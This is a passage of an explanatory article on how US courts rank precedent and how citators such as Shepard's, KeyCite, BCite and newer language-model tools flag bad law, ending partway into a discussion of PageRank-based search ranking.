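# How legal research tools rank case law by authority, and where they fail

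## How courts rank decisions and how research tools cite them

Legal research means finding the statutes, court decisions and other sources that govern a legal question. Much of the law in the United States is found in court decisions, because judges treat earlier decisions as a reason, and sometimes an obligation, to decide the same way. A lawyer who cites a decision therefore needs to know how much weight the judge must give it. To find out, lawyers use search engines for databases of decisions, citators (services that list the later decisions citing a case and label how they treated it) and, since about 2023, research assistants built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text). All of these tools depend on a ranking that the courts developed mostly before computers existed.

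### Which courts bind which

Lawyers call the practice of following earlier decisions stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided". According to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a decision controls a federal court if it comes from a higher court whose territory includes the place where the lower court sits. Such a decision is binding authority, and the judge must follow it on the question it settled, even if the judge thinks it is a poor decision. Most other decisions are persuasive authority, which a judge may consider but need not follow. A court's own past decisions are a special case that is important on appeal.

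The federal courts have three levels. The 94 district courts, at the bottom, hold trials. Twelve regional courts of appeals hear appeals from them, each for its own "circuit", usually a group of states. A thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears appeals in patent cases and some other subjects from the whole country. The Supreme Court is at the top. Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit, so a federal trial judge in Cleveland must follow decisions of the Sixth Circuit and the Supreme Court, but may disagree with those of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West.

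In practice the middle level settles most questions. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, and it decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 Term. The twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,369 precedential opinions in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026). These courts often disagree. The Congressional Research Service collected 106 decisions from 2025 in which a court acknowledged a split that was still open in early 2026. A statement of federal law can therefore be correct in Ohio and wrong in California, and a research tool without information about the lawyer's court cannot give the right answer for both states.

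Courts of appeals normally decide cases in panels of three judges. They all follow the law of the circuit, a doctrine under which the first published panel decision on a question generally binds every later panel until the Supreme Court or the full court (sitting "en banc") overrules it, or until Congress changes the statute.

A dispute over a nurse's job shows how strictly earlier panel decisions bind later panels of the same appeals court. Susan Lewis, who sometimes used a wheelchair, lost her post at a Tennessee nursing home in 2006 and sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The trial judge told the jury that she could win only if her disability was the sole reason for the dismissal, and she lost. The instruction came from *Monette v. Electronic Data Systems Corp.*, a 1996 decision by a Sixth Circuit panel. By the time of her appeal, eight of the ten circuits that had considered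 the question required employees to prove less. In *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition Corp.* (2011), a Sixth Circuit panel still ruled against her because it was "powerless to overrule" *Monette*, right or wrong. Four earlier panels had reached the same conclusion. Judge Griffin voted to apply the precedent but called it "misguided" in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome). Fourteen months later, the full court dropped the sole-cause rule for the ADA and gave Lewis a new trial in *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition Corp.* (2012).

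All this holds for published opinions, but most opinions are unpublished, which means that the judges chose not to make them precedents. Many are still available online. *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2021) describes them as typically short, with abbreviated reasoning, and some are a single sentence long. Their share has grown. The Ninth Circuit's *Hart v. Massanari* (2001) put non-binding decisions at almost four-fifths of what the courts of appeals decided on the merits. For the year to September 2025, U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* gives 85.9 percent unpublished across the regional circuits, with 61.9 percent in the First Circuit, 86.1 in the Sixth and 92.2 in the Ninth. Brown and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2018 the courts published 17.4 percent of their opinions in civil appeals generally, but only 3.5 percent in civil rights cases brought by prisoners,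 so a lawyer in a prison case has much less binding law to find.

Lawyers may still cite unpublished opinions. A federal rule stops courts from banning citations to those issued since 2007, and the Sixth Circuit allows citations to older ones too. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog quotes the court as saying that unpublished opinions do not bind later panels, though their reasoning may be "instructive".

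Each state has its own court system, which has the final word on that state's law. A federal judge applying Ohio contract law follows the Ohio Supreme Court. Federal trial and appeals courts do not bind state courts, even those in the same city. Only the US Supreme Court does, and only on federal law. The names of state courts are an unreliable guide to their rank. The Court of Appeals is the highest court in New York and an intermediate one in Virginia, as Wayne and colleagues warn, so software that ranks state decisions needs a table of courts for each state.

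### What counts as the decision

Only the holding of a binding opinion has binding force. The holding is what the court had to decide about the law to resolve the case. The 2012 *Lewis* opinion has two holdings that matter here. An employee suing under the ADA need not show that disability was the sole cause of the dismissal, but showing that it was "a motivating factor" is not enough. That phrase comes from a different statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The employer had asked for the sole-cause test and Lewis for the motivating-factor test, and the court had to rule on both before a new jury could hear the case.

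The same document also contains much that is not holding. The majority remarked that Congress had reworded the ADA in 2008 and that the new wording also lacks a sole-cause test, but conceded that the amended law "does not cover this lawsuit". Lawyers call such a passing remark dictum (plural dicta). Someone dismissed after the amendment can quote it to a judge as a hint of the court's thinking, but not as something the court decided. Several paragraphs set out the employer's argument that another section of the ADA tied its test to that of the older Rehabilitation Act, which does use the word "solely". The court rejected the argument, but anyone searching for that section will still find the argument clearly stated. Seven of the sixteen judges also wrote or joined partial dissents, which are opinions that disagree with some of the result. Dissents are not binding, but courts issue them in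 the same document and under the same citation as the majority's opinion.

Deciding how far a holding extends takes judgment, and experienced judges differ over it. In 2009 the Supreme Court decided *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, which held that an employee suing for age discrimination must show that the employer would not have acted without that motive. The 2011 *Lewis* panel reported that neither it nor the parties had found any Supreme Court decision inconsistent with the sole-cause rule. The full court wrote the next year that "Gross resolves this case." *Gross* concerned a different statute, so how far its reasoning extended was open to argument. The two *Lewis* opinions also differ on a plainer question, which is whether the Tenth Circuit used the sole-cause test for the ADA. In 2011 the panel named it as apparently the only other court that did; in 2012 the full court listed it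 among those that did not, citing a different Tenth Circuit case. Any score of how well a machine identifies what a case stands for is subject to some of the same uncertainty.

### How a decision loses force

A decision is good law as long as it, or the point in it that someone wants to use, has not lost its force through later decisions or legislation. Negative treatment is the general name for what later courts do to weaken it. From most to least severe, the main kinds are these:

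1. Reversal and vacatur happen in the same case. A higher court, or the same court on rehearing, undoes the judgment. Reversal substitutes the opposite outcome, while vacatur cancels the decision, sometimes without any ruling on whether it was right. In the Sixth Circuit the full court vacates a panel's opinion merely by agreeing to rehear the case.
2. Overruling happens in a later, separate case. A court with the power to do so rejects the earlier rule. The parties to the old case keep their result, but nobody else can rely on the rule. *Monette* met this fate on the ADA in 2012.
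3. Limiting keeps the rule and confines it to fewer situations.
4. Criticism leaves the rule in force. The later court, or one of its judges, thinks the decision wrong and lacks the power or the wish to overrule it, as with Judge Griffin in 2011.
5. Distinguishing is the mildest. The later court finds that its own case differs in some way that matters, and the earlier decision keeps its full force where it does apply.

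Congress can also remove the legal basis for a decision by amending the statute the court interpreted, even if no later judge has mentioned the decision.

The ranking of decisions is only approximate at the top. When the Supreme Court vacated a Ninth Circuit ruling on interviews with children in 2011, the Oregon Department of Justice wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011) that the ruling "no longer has any legal effect". That is correct as far as binding authority goes, but a vacated decision can still be persuasive. In *Hart*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an Eighth Circuit decision, "while vacated, continues to have persuasive force", and then answered it in a long opinion.

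Courts can also overrule a decision on one point and leave it standing on another. In *Maddox v. University of Tennessee* (1995), the Sixth Circuit applied the sole-cause test to claims under both the ADA and the Rehabilitation Act. In 2012 it rejected the test for the ADA but kept it for the Rehabilitation Act, whose text includes the word "solely." After that, a lawyer could still rely on *Maddox* for the test under the Rehabilitation Act but would lose by relying on it under the ADA. A single warning flag on the whole case would be misleading in both situations. Decisions by panels that had followed *Monette* on the ADA also lost force on this point, whether or not the 2012 opinion named them.

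*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) expresses the basic rules for ranking decisions formally, using court rank, date and overruling. Partial overruling and the breadth of a holding are harder to formalize.

### Five decisions in an Ohio courtroom

Suppose a federal trial judge in Ohio has to decide what an employee must prove under the ADA, and the lawyers cite five decisions.

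| Decision cited | Does it bind? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Supreme Court decision on the same question | Yes | The Supreme Court has the last word on federal law everywhere |
| A published Sixth Circuit decision, such as *Lewis* (2012) | Yes, if nothing later has displaced it | It comes from a higher court, and Ohio is in that court's circuit |
| A Ninth Circuit decision | No, persuasive only | Ohio is outside the Ninth Circuit |
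| A decision by another federal trial judge in Ohio | No, persuasive only | The two judges are on the same level |
| An overruled Sixth Circuit decision, such as *Monette* (1996) on sole cause | No | The right court made the rule, and later withdrew it |

Judges facing a new question still consider persuasive decisions from other courts. In *Hart*, the Ninth Circuit called it bad form to ignore contrary authority. A court that acknowledges such authority may then decide differently.

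A federal trial judge's decision does not bind another judge in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. The Supreme Court stated this general rule in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). A year later, *Stare Decisis in the Inferior Courts* (Mead, 2012) still found the practice of trial courts toward their own past decisions "varied and uncertain". In March 2010, before *Camreta*, a federal trial court in Ohio had declared itself bound by its own earlier judgments wherever higher courts were silent. *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traced the claim to a 1927 New York decision that the Ohio court had cited. The New York judge had written only of comity, meaning courtesy between judges, and had then declined to follow the earlier ruling. The Ohio court had cited a real case that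 did not support its claim, years before language models could have caused such an error.

### Reading a citation

A citation gives the location of a case, in a form that dates from when finding one meant taking a book off a shelf. Early English reports were privately produced and not very faithful. Edward Coke published his account of a 1584 case in 1602, and he often bent earlier decisions toward what he thought the law should be. Late in the nineteenth century, the West Company began printing accurate, comprehensive volumes in a standard format, which, according to *Hart*, helped make strict binding precedent possible.

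Here is the citation for the sole-cause rule:

*Monette v. Electronic Data Systems Corp.*, 90 F.3d 1173, 1178 (6th Cir. 1996)

The names are those of the two sides. "F.3d" is the reporter, the series of volumes that prints the decision, here the third series of the Federal Reporter. The volume is 90, and the case begins on page 1173. The next number, 1178, is the pincite, the exact page that supports the point. The parenthesis gives the court and the year, and is the most useful part for ranking authority. It can also include other details, such as "(en banc)", which marks a decision of the full court. The reporter can also be useful for ranking. The *Lewis* panel, for example, cited two earlier decisions from "F. App'x", the Federal Appendix, a series for unpublished opinions.

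Online opinions have no pages, so databases insert the printed page numbers into the text. In one online copy of the 2011 *Lewis* opinion, which begins at page 879, the marker "*882" appears partway through the first sentence of Judge Griffin's concurrence. A quotation with the pincite 882 therefore comes from one judge's separate opinion, which a reader will notice only by opening the page. One decision can also have several citations. Midpage's *Lewis v. Humboldt Acquisition Corp., Inc.* lists the en banc ruling as both 681 F.3d 312 and 2012 WL 1889389, a number in the Westlaw database.

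People often get these details wrong. On the day of the en banc ruling, the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog gave *Monette*'s volume as 990 instead of 90. The reporter had only reached the 600s, so volume 990 did not exist. The court's own opinion drops "Data" from the company's name when it introduces the case. A program that checks whether names and numbers match has to distinguish errors like these from made-up cases. A standard citation like *Monette*'s also doesn't record what later happened to the case, so it looks the same now as it did in 1996.

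### How AI research tools use cases

A language model can answer a legal question without a database. Asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, it gives the year that its training makes likely, which tends to be right for a famous case and may be wrong for an obscure one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a closed-book exam. The large legal publishers have instead adopted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a two-step process that makes the exam open-book.

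In the first step, retrieval, the system searches a collection for documents that bear on the question. It may match keywords, or it may compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In that case, it picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. In the second step, generation, the system gives the model the question and the retrieved documents, and the model writes an answer from both. Many products add filters before and after these steps.

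Either step can go wrong, as the *Lewis* litigation shows. A lawyer in Ohio might ask whether an employee must prove that disability was the only reason for a dismissal. *Monette* is an excellent textual match, and so is the 2011 panel opinion, which says that *Monette*'s holding, unless overruled, "remains good law in this circuit". Both come from the right court and address the right question, but neither has had any force on that question since 2012, and similarity of wording does not reflect this. A designer can store court, date and later treatment as separate fields and filter on them, and Magesh and colleagues argue that a good legal tool needs careful attention to such non-textual elements.

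When a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model can also generate a wrong answer even when it has retrieved a real and relevant case. It may have seen far more text about the general rule in training, and may follow that rule instead of the retrieved case. Checking that the link to the case works will not reveal the error.

Whichever tool supplied a case, a lawyer can check it in four ways. A matching name and number show that the case exists, and the text at the pincite shows whether it says what it is cited for. Later decisions and statutes show whether it is still good law, and the deciding court's place in the hierarchy shows whether it binds the court hearing the dispute. A brief filed in federal court in Cleveland today that cites *Monette*, at page 1178, for the sole-cause rule under the ADA would pass three of these checks. The case exists, the rule is on that page, and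 published Sixth Circuit decisions bind federal district judges in Ohio. The brief would fail the third check, because the Sixth Circuit, sitting en banc, rejected the sole-cause rule in 2012.

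## The commercial citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite

Lawyers run the third check with a citator. Someone who opens *Monette* in a legal database sees a coloured symbol next to its name. The symbol links to a list of later decisions, each labelled with its effect on *Monette*. The leading citators in the United States are Shepard's, from LexisNexis; KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw; and BCite, from Bloomberg Law. Shepard's dates from 1873, when Frank Shepard had the idea of pasting notes about later decisions into the margins of printed cases, and lawyers still say "Shepardize" for checking a case. KeyCite followed in the 1990s.

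### From a new opinion to a flag

In LexisNexis' *Shepard's Citations Explained by the Experts*, two managers of the product describe how it processes new opinions. The company gathers opinions from close to 1,200 sources. Software finds the citations in each new opinion and links the opinion to every older case it cites. Editors and automated tools then check for errors, since a wrong volume number, such as the 990 that the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog gave for *Monette*, would break the link. Next, editors with legal training read the opinion and decide how it treated each case it cites. They record this as a label on the link between the two cases, such as "followed by" or "overruled by". Each label is assigned a colour, which appears on the older case.

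LexisNexis' *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013) divides the same work into 29 steps. Editors correct the text, trace each lawsuit's path through the appeals and label the treatments, but they aren't involved in receiving the files, converting them or giving each case an identifier. The company audits samples of the finished work at five points. The reading takes a lot of labour, and the two managers said their team had worked on more than 428,000 cases in a single year.

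Thomson Reuters also leaves the judgment to people. A KeyCite editor says in the company's promotional video *Your Efficiency is Our Priority* that "it's important for a human to do that work and not an algorithm," because different decisions may word the same thing differently. But Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian who compared the two services in 2013, assumed from the look of her data alone that an algorithm probably chose KeyCite's labels. Demir and Canbaz (2026) say in *Validate Your Authority* that Bloomberg Law employs a team of legal editors for BCite, as its two rivals do for their citators. James (2026) writes in *Citators in the AI Age* that publishers are using AI more in making citators and that automation threatens the editors' role.

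The colours differ between services. LexisNexis describes its own and its rival's main ones like this:

| Colour | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer good law | No longer good law |
| Orange | Validity questioned | Not among its main flags |
| Yellow | Possible negative treatment | Some negative treatment |
| Green | Positive treatment | Not among its main flags |
| Blue | Significant analysis available | Not among its main flags |

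Shepard's editors choose each label from a fixed list that defines and ranks every term. KeyCite's labels stay closer to the later court's wording ("declined to extend by", "called into doubt by", "not followed as dicta"). *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) found no published definitions for them.

### What a flag leaves out

Shepard's marks a case red even if a court has overruled only part of it, according to the definitions Kirschenfeld quotes, so a decision like *Maddox* can look less authoritative than it is. The University of San Diego guide to citators therefore tells researchers who see a red flag to find out which point of law is no longer good law. Vanderbilt University warns that the negative treatment may concern a different issue from the researcher's, and that the only way to find out is to read the later cases.

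A yellow symbol can also understate the damage to a case. In early 2015, *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 Eleventh Circuit decision, had a yellow symbol in both KeyCite and Shepard's. Both services identified the same later opinion as the most damaging, which KeyCite labeled "declined to follow by" and Shepard's labeled "criticized by". Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, a much simpler program, had found a different opinion in which a judge noted that the Eleventh Circuit overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds" in 2003. This meant that *Mulhall* was no longer good law on some point other than the one the judge was citing it for. A lawyer who needed the overruled point would have seen a mild warning about something else in KeyCite and Shepard's.

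The colour also doesn't show whether the later court had any power over the earlier one. Shepard's defines "criticized by" as disagreement from a court that may lack the authority to affect the older case, and puts it under yellow. One of Kirschenfeld's examples is *United States v. Dorfman*, a federal trial court decision from Illinois on wiretap applications. In 1998 a federal trial judge in Massachusetts rejected a suggestion in it. Shepard's recorded this as "criticized by" and KeyCite as "rejected by", and KeyCite had a yellow flag on the case. A trial judge in Massachusetts can't weaken a decision from Illinois, so for a lawyer in Chicago the flag meant only that a judge elsewhere disagreed.

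Citators can also lag behind changes in the law. LexisNexis said in 2013 that new opinions arrived every fifteen minutes and that its editors added treatments within hours. Even at that speed, a brief filed on the afternoon of an overruling could rely on a case that still looks sound. Changes made by statute can take longer to appear because they depend on a later opinion. Shepard's uses the label "questioned by" where a statute has undone a decision, but the label describes what a later opinion wrote, so the old case gets no label if Congress changes the law and no judge mentions the case.

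The hardest problem for a citator is a case that looks sound but rests on an overruled one, like the panel decisions that had followed *Monette*. In 2018, Thomson Reuters added a warning for such cases, called "Overruling Risk", to KeyCite in its Westlaw Edge product, according to the legal technology blog Dewey B Strategic. The warning appears even when no later court has said anything against the case itself.

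LexisNexis has a similar "At Risk" indicator, which its managers say it infers from its editors' labels. If the editors have recorded that case B followed case A, and later that case C overturned A on the same point of law, the company can infer that B may no longer be good law. This inference depends on the labels being accurate. If an editor recorded C as merely distinguishing A, B gets no warning, and if B relied on A for a different point, a warning would be a false alarm.

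### How often the labels are wrong

William Taylor's comparison of Shepard's with the then new KeyCite, published in the *Law Library Journal* in 2000, was for years the leading study. Taylor compared how complete, current and accurate the services were. He defined accuracy as whether a service correctly identified every later opinion that treated a case negatively. Kirschenfeld points out that this is closer to recall, the share of real negative treatments that a service finds. Taylor and others who compared the two services in those years concluded that each had its own weaknesses and that a careful researcher should consult both. The vendors objected, and the journal printed two replies, by Jane Morris and Daniel Dabney, in the same volume.

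In 2018 the same journal published a more thorough test, Paul Hellyer's *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy*. Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, believed it was the largest statistical comparison of how well citators identify bad law, and the first to include BCite, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) describes the sample. Hellyer started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984, looked them up in all three services and collected 357 pairs of cases. Each pair consisted of one of these decisions and a later opinion that at least one service had labelled as treating it negatively.

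He then read the later opinions and judged the treatment himself. According to Demir and Canbaz, who reused his judgments to test language models, he could mark a service's label as acceptable, write the correct label in brackets beside it, or class the pair as ambiguous because reasonable experts might disagree. Several labels could be acceptable for one pair, so "criticized by" was not counted as an error where "questioned by" would also have been acceptable. He classed only 28 of the 357 pairs as ambiguous.

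All three services reported negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs (15 percent), and in 40 pairs (11 percent) they also agreed in substance on the kind of treatment. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports failure rates, measured against Hellyer's reading, of 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite. These rates combine two kinds of failure. In some pairs, the service left out the later opinion or labelled it as positive or neutral, so the lawyer got no warning from that pair. In others, the service gave a warning but misdescribed the treatment, for example by labelling an overruling as "distinguished by".

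Most of the negative treatment in the sample was mild, so a failure rate of one third does not mean that a third of all overruled cases looked sound. Demir and Canbaz could retrieve the later opinion for 239 of the unambiguous pairs. "Distinguished by" was an acceptable label for 132 of these, while only 30 involved an overruling, a reversal or something equally final. According to Jotwell's review, the opinions that the services left out entirely were unpublished, and those matter less to most lawyers. At least one service also gave a false alarm in 10 of the 239 pairs, reporting negative treatment where Hellyer found none.

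Serious errors were rare, but all three services made them. The US Supreme Court had later overruled four of the cases in the sample. Each service got at least one of those wrong, and one failed to label three of them as overruled. Hellyer also traced how such a mistake led to errors in the labels for other citing opinions. The three services were much harder to rank on these worst errors than the overall rates suggest.

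The sample includes only treatments that at least one service noticed, so it omits any that all three missed, and the true miss rates are probably higher. It covers one court and one month in 1984, and one person judged the answers. The figures are also eight years old, and the services have done a good deal of editing since.

Close calls probably don't explain most of the disagreement among the citators. The services disagreed about whether there was negative treatment in 304 pairs, and Hellyer found only 28 ambiguous, so this holds even if he was too strict about ambiguity. A defender of the citators might still say that labels are a matter of opinion, since the two *Lewis* opinions put the Tenth Circuit on opposite sides of the same question. Hellyer answered that none of the services marked any pair as open to interpretation, and all of them presented their labels as fact. If the labels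 are opinions, what a lawyer learns about a case depends mostly on which company the firm pays.

Other comparisons measured different things but also found large differences between the services. Kirschenfeld took 116 cases with a yellow KeyCite flag and compared which later opinion each service treated as most damaging. Shepard's and KeyCite had the same opinion for 31 of them. Shepard's doesn't identify a single most damaging opinion, so Kirschenfeld used the first one in its most severe group, which may explain some of the mismatches. For 12 of the 31, the two services used the same label, always "distinguished by". He read the 17 where the labels clearly differed and judged Shepard's slightly more accurate, with both labels equally good in five.

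Mart's 2013 study compared the lists of citing cases that each service attaches to a particular point of law in a decision. Filevine reports that the lists for 90 decisions overlapped by only 33 percent. Of Shepard's results, 42 percent were relevant and missing from KeyCite, while 31 percent of KeyCite's results were relevant and missing from Shepard's. Mart, like Taylor, advised using more than one source. That advice is sound, but some lawyers can afford only one subscription.

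Hellyer showed his results to all three companies before publication, and the article includes some of their criticisms with his responses. The services have changed since the early comparisons. Besides the warnings for cases that rest on overruled ones, Shepard's now has a "Reason for Signal" feature, which shows the passage in the later opinion that led to the signal, so a lawyer can catch a wrong label in a minute or so instead of having to trust it. LexisNexis also announced a comparison of its own in *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025). The claim in that title is about quantity, while Hellyer examined whether the labels were right, and a service that attaches more labels has more chances to attach a wrong one.

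### Citators built with language models

Software could find some overruled cases long before language models. In 2013 Bad Law Bot did little more than search opinions for the set phrases lawyers use to note a case's later history, such as "overruled by". It identified 44,624 cases. Fastcase's staff checked 3,800 of them in KeyCite and found a red flag on 3,465 (91 percent), a yellow flag on 227 and no flag on 108. A simple program can therefore usually find a case when a judge has said in standard words that it is no longer good law. But courts often undermine a case without using those words, and finding such cases seemed to need an editor.

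Language models can read such passages, which has made citators affordable for smaller companies to build. Most of the evidence on how well these work comes from the companies themselves. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reported that the start-up Paxton had built one with no human editors and claimed 94 percent accuracy on 2,400 examples from a Stanford dataset, CaseHOLD. Paxton also published a sample of the cases with explanations and a human review of each. But the test was easy. Demir and Canbaz describe the task in the dataset as deciding from a single sentence whether a case was overruled, whereas an editor has to find the sentence first and then choose among a dozen or more kinds of treatment. Paxton's badges also have some of the same gaps as the older flags. According to Paxton's *Citations and AI Citator*, yellow covers decisions that later courts refined, distinguished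 or questioned, and the user has to open the full analysis to learn which.

The research company vLex was more cautious with its citator, Cert, and had people validate the results. Cert is now part of Clio Library, and Clio describes it as a combination of technology and a team of legal experts. It covers only case law.

Midpage, another small research company, instead analyses treatment only when the later court had authority over the earlier decision or was the same court, according to its technical documentation. Its citator records citations from lower courts and other jurisdictions but does not analyse them. Each analysed entry has a category (negative, caution or neutral), an explanation and a supporting quotation from the later opinion. Limiting analysis to these courts would have prevented *Dorfman*'s warning from Massachusetts, but it also means that lawyers miss early signs of trouble.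 The other circuits' disagreement with *Monette* would not have been flagged, though it was the best available hint that the full Sixth Circuit might change its mind. Midpage's *Future Citators* cited Hellyer's failure rates as a reason to expect that an AI citator could do better than Shepard's and KeyCite, and announced that Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab would help to evaluate Midpage's citator.

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, set out in 2025 to build a citator that anyone could use and inspect. The citator is the most open of these efforts but is unfinished. WisBlawg's *Is It Still Good Law?* (2025) quotes the project's aim of serving small firms and people without lawyers, who often can't pay for commercial services. The project first tested several language models on the labelling task. Free Law Project (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet,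 an Anthropic model from 2024, was the only one with a recall above 90 percent and an F1 score above 80 percent.

The F1 score combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of a system's flags that are right, by the formula 2PR/(P + R). A model that only just met both thresholds would have a precision of 72 percent, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in a tool that misses few overruled cases and whose users read the flagged passage anyway. Models have improved much since then, so the scores are best treated as an early baseline.

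The project needed a set of correct answers to grade newer models. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes how 30 law librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks were reading opinions and labelling negative treatments. At least two people read each case, and a third decided when they disagreed. By September 2025 the volunteers had worked through more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court cases, and close to 4,000 had final labels. Work on the lower federal courts and the state courts was at an earlier stage.

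Two of the categories address Hellyer's complaint about opinions presented as fact. "Ambiguous" is for citations the experts could not agree on, and "Unverifiable" is for those where the model's prediction is uncertain or lacks solid evidence. In November 2025, Free Law Project was still looking for volunteers and described the citator as in development.

In September 2026, Ryan Anderson, chief executive of the case-management software company Filevine, told Legal Tech Monitor that its new citator performs as well as Shepard's and KeyCite or better. The design addresses the main weakness of a flag by letting the user check a highlighted passage in an opinion rather than the whole case. The system follows the network of citations and separately searches for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the case. Language models then compare the most likely candidates with the passage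 and write a report that rates how serious each conflict is. The search for similar reasoning could find contradictory decisions that don't cite each other, which a citator that relies on citations alone would miss. *Gross* and *Monette* were roughly such a pair until the full Sixth Circuit connected them in 2012.

With this design, a lawyer who highlights one holding might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another. John Rizner, who led the work, confirmed that this could happen. Anderson thought that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested it. Filevine has evaluated a different product, its companion tool for checking briefs, in a paper it had not yet published in September.

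Filevine cites Hellyer's and Mart's studies as evidence against the older citators, along with a check of its own. Rizner looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, and found 28 negative treatments in published opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 percent. He concluded that a firm with only one of the services might miss opinions whichever one it used. But if the percentage is a share of all the opinions found, it fits 12 shared opinions out of 29, which would mean Westlaw had all but one of the opinions on Lexis. Errors in Shepard's and KeyCite also don't show that a new citator makes fewer. Showing that would take a test like Hellyer's that compares the old and new services on the same cases, with reviewers who work for none of them.

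James would have courts publish their own citators instead of leaving the work to private companies. A court that overrules a decision is in the best position to say so and to identify the point it overruled. The court would still have to deal with cases it did not mention, such as the panel decisions that had followed *Monette*.

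## A search system that scores citations and court rank

A citator helps with a case the lawyer has already found. The cases a lawyer finds depend on how a search engine orders its results, because a busy lawyer may open only the first few. The order matters even more in an AI research tool, because the language model writes its answer from a handful of passages at the top of the list.

### What text matching misses

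Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, tested how well different search methods find an overruling. The collection held 122 pairs of Supreme Court decisions, and in each pair the second decision overruled the first. The questions had the form "Is *Plessy v. Ferguson* still good law and controlling precedent?", and a search succeeded if the overruling opinion was among the first five results. Keyword search succeeded for 89.3 percent of the questions and embeddings for 17.2 percent. A question about *Plessy* resembles *Plessy* more than it resembles the decision that overruled it, so embeddings favour the overruled case. Keyword search did well because an overruling opinion usually names the case it overrules.

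The 89.3 percent is probably a best case, because the collection had only 244 opinions, each with its name and citation at the top, and every question named the old case. A keyword search has far fewer useful words to match when a lawyer describes a problem without naming a case. Judges also use different words from the people who search. Of 82 passages from overruling opinions, 88 percent contained words like "overrule" or "abrogate", and none contained "good law" or "controlling precedent". The embedding model was small, but in Bacellar's parallel test on software security notices, models up to fifteen times its size did no better.

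Bacellar's best result, 92.6 percent, came from a two-stage search that finds the old case with embeddings and then looks up its overruling in an index. With so few pairs, the small lead over keyword search could be chance. The second stage also works only if someone has already recorded the overruling, which is what a citator does.

de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives a general reason to expect this kind of failure. A legal rule gains or loses force through an event, such as a repeal or a later ruling, and the distance between two texts is no record of events. De Martim writes mainly about legislation, but the argument fits *Monette* just as well.

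### Passages, citations and courts

A search system can keep text matching and add points for authority. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind for fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. The prototype is meant for people without a lawyer whose videos a platform has taken down after a copyright complaint. Courts weigh four factors in fair use disputes: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

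The collection is small, with 283 opinions from 209 cases, decided by 51 courts between 1976 and 2025. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, copies out the passages in each opinion that deal with the facts, each of the four factors and the conclusion. The system then computes embeddings for these passages and compares them with the user's complaint or description. It splits up the opinions because two disputes over film clips, for example, can look alike as a whole but differ on the first factor if one of the clips is a parody.

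The measure of authority is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. To see how it works on case law, imagine a reader who opens an opinion at random, picks one of its citations at random, opens that case and carries on in the same way. Every so often the reader gets bored and starts again from a random opinion. The PageRank of an opinion is the share of time that the reader spends on it in the long run. For an opinion *i* in a collection of *N*, the formula is:

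PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/k(j)

The sum runs over every opinion *j* that cites *i*, and k(j) is the number of citations that *j* makes. The constant *d*, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a citation instead of jumping to a random opinion. A reader who reaches an opinion that cites no others also jumps to a random one, which adds the same small amount to every score. Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

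Suppose a collection has three opinions, from 1990, 2000 and 2010. The 2000 opinion cites the 1990 one, and the 2010 opinion cites both. PageRank's simulated reader spends about 52 percent of the time on the oldest opinion, 28 percent on the middle one and 20 percent on the newest. A plain count gives them two, one and zero citations. Unlike a plain count, PageRank gives more weight to citations from prominent opinions. There is some evidence that this helps. According to *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), Fowler and colleagues studied about 30,000 Supreme Court decisions and found that PageRank and similar measures predicted legal importance better than simple counts.

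Ho and colleagues run PageRank a second time on a network of courts, where the links follow the path of appeals. Trial courts lead to courts of appeals and those lead to the Supreme Court, so the imaginary reader tends to drift upwards. The final score of a case combines three numbers:

s = w_text × TextSim + w_cit × Citation + w_court × Court

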